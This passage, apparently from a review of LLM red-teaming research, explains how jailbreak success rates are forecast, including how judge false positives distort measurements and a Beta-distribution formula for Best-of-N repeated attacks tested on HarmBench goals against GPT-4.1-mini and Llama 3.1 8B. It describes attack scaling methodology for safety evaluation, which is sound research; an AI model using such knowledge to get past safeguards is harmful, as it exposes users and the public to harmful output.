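The forecast also depends on measuring very small probabilities correctly. Most of the experiments used no judge. The researchers instead calculated the target model's probability of writing one particular harmful text, or a telling word within it. This avoids false alarms but misses every other way to express the same information. A learned judge would cover more, but its errors could ruin the forecast. If a judge with a false-positive rate of 0.1% scored repeated answers to the inputs in the example, the riskiest of 100 inputs would appear to fail 0.1% of the time, and the riskiest of 1,000 would appear to fail 0.11% of the time. Although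 false alarms raise the measured failure rates, here they would also hide how fast the true rate grows, and the forecast for 100,000 inputs would be about 0.13% when the truth is 10%.

#### Many attempts at the same goal

A determined attacker can also try the same harmful goal again and again. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict how many goals such an attacker will achieve. They assume that each goal has its own fixed chance of success per attempt and that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. One of its two parameters, α, determines how quickly the remaining goals fall. If S(n) is the share of goals achieved within n attempts, the prediction for N attempts is

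S(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − S(n)) × (n/N)^α

For example, if attacks achieve 60% of goals within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the formula predicts that they will achieve 80% within 1,000. A cruder method uses each goal's observed success rate as its true chance of success, so it treats a goal with no successes in 100 attempts as impossible.

The researchers tested three attackers against GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B on 159 goals from HarmBench. From 100 attempts per goal, their formula predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the cruder method. One attacker did worse than another on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth, so ranking attackers by single attempts can mislead.

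The formula doesn't allow for goals that the target model always resists, so its predicted success rate approaches 100% for every model as N grows. This makes little difference at 1,000 attempts but could matter at a million.

More importantly, Feng and colleagues treat the judge's verdicts as the truth, so their small forecasting error measures only how well they predict those verdicts. For one attacker against Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate at 1,000 attempts was 97.55% according to the HarmBench classifier and 87.99% according to another judge. This gap of almost ten percentage points is about six times the average forecasting error. False alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts, as in the Best-of-N results described earlier, so a forecast fitted to the judge's verdicts can predict growth in false alarms as well as in real successes.
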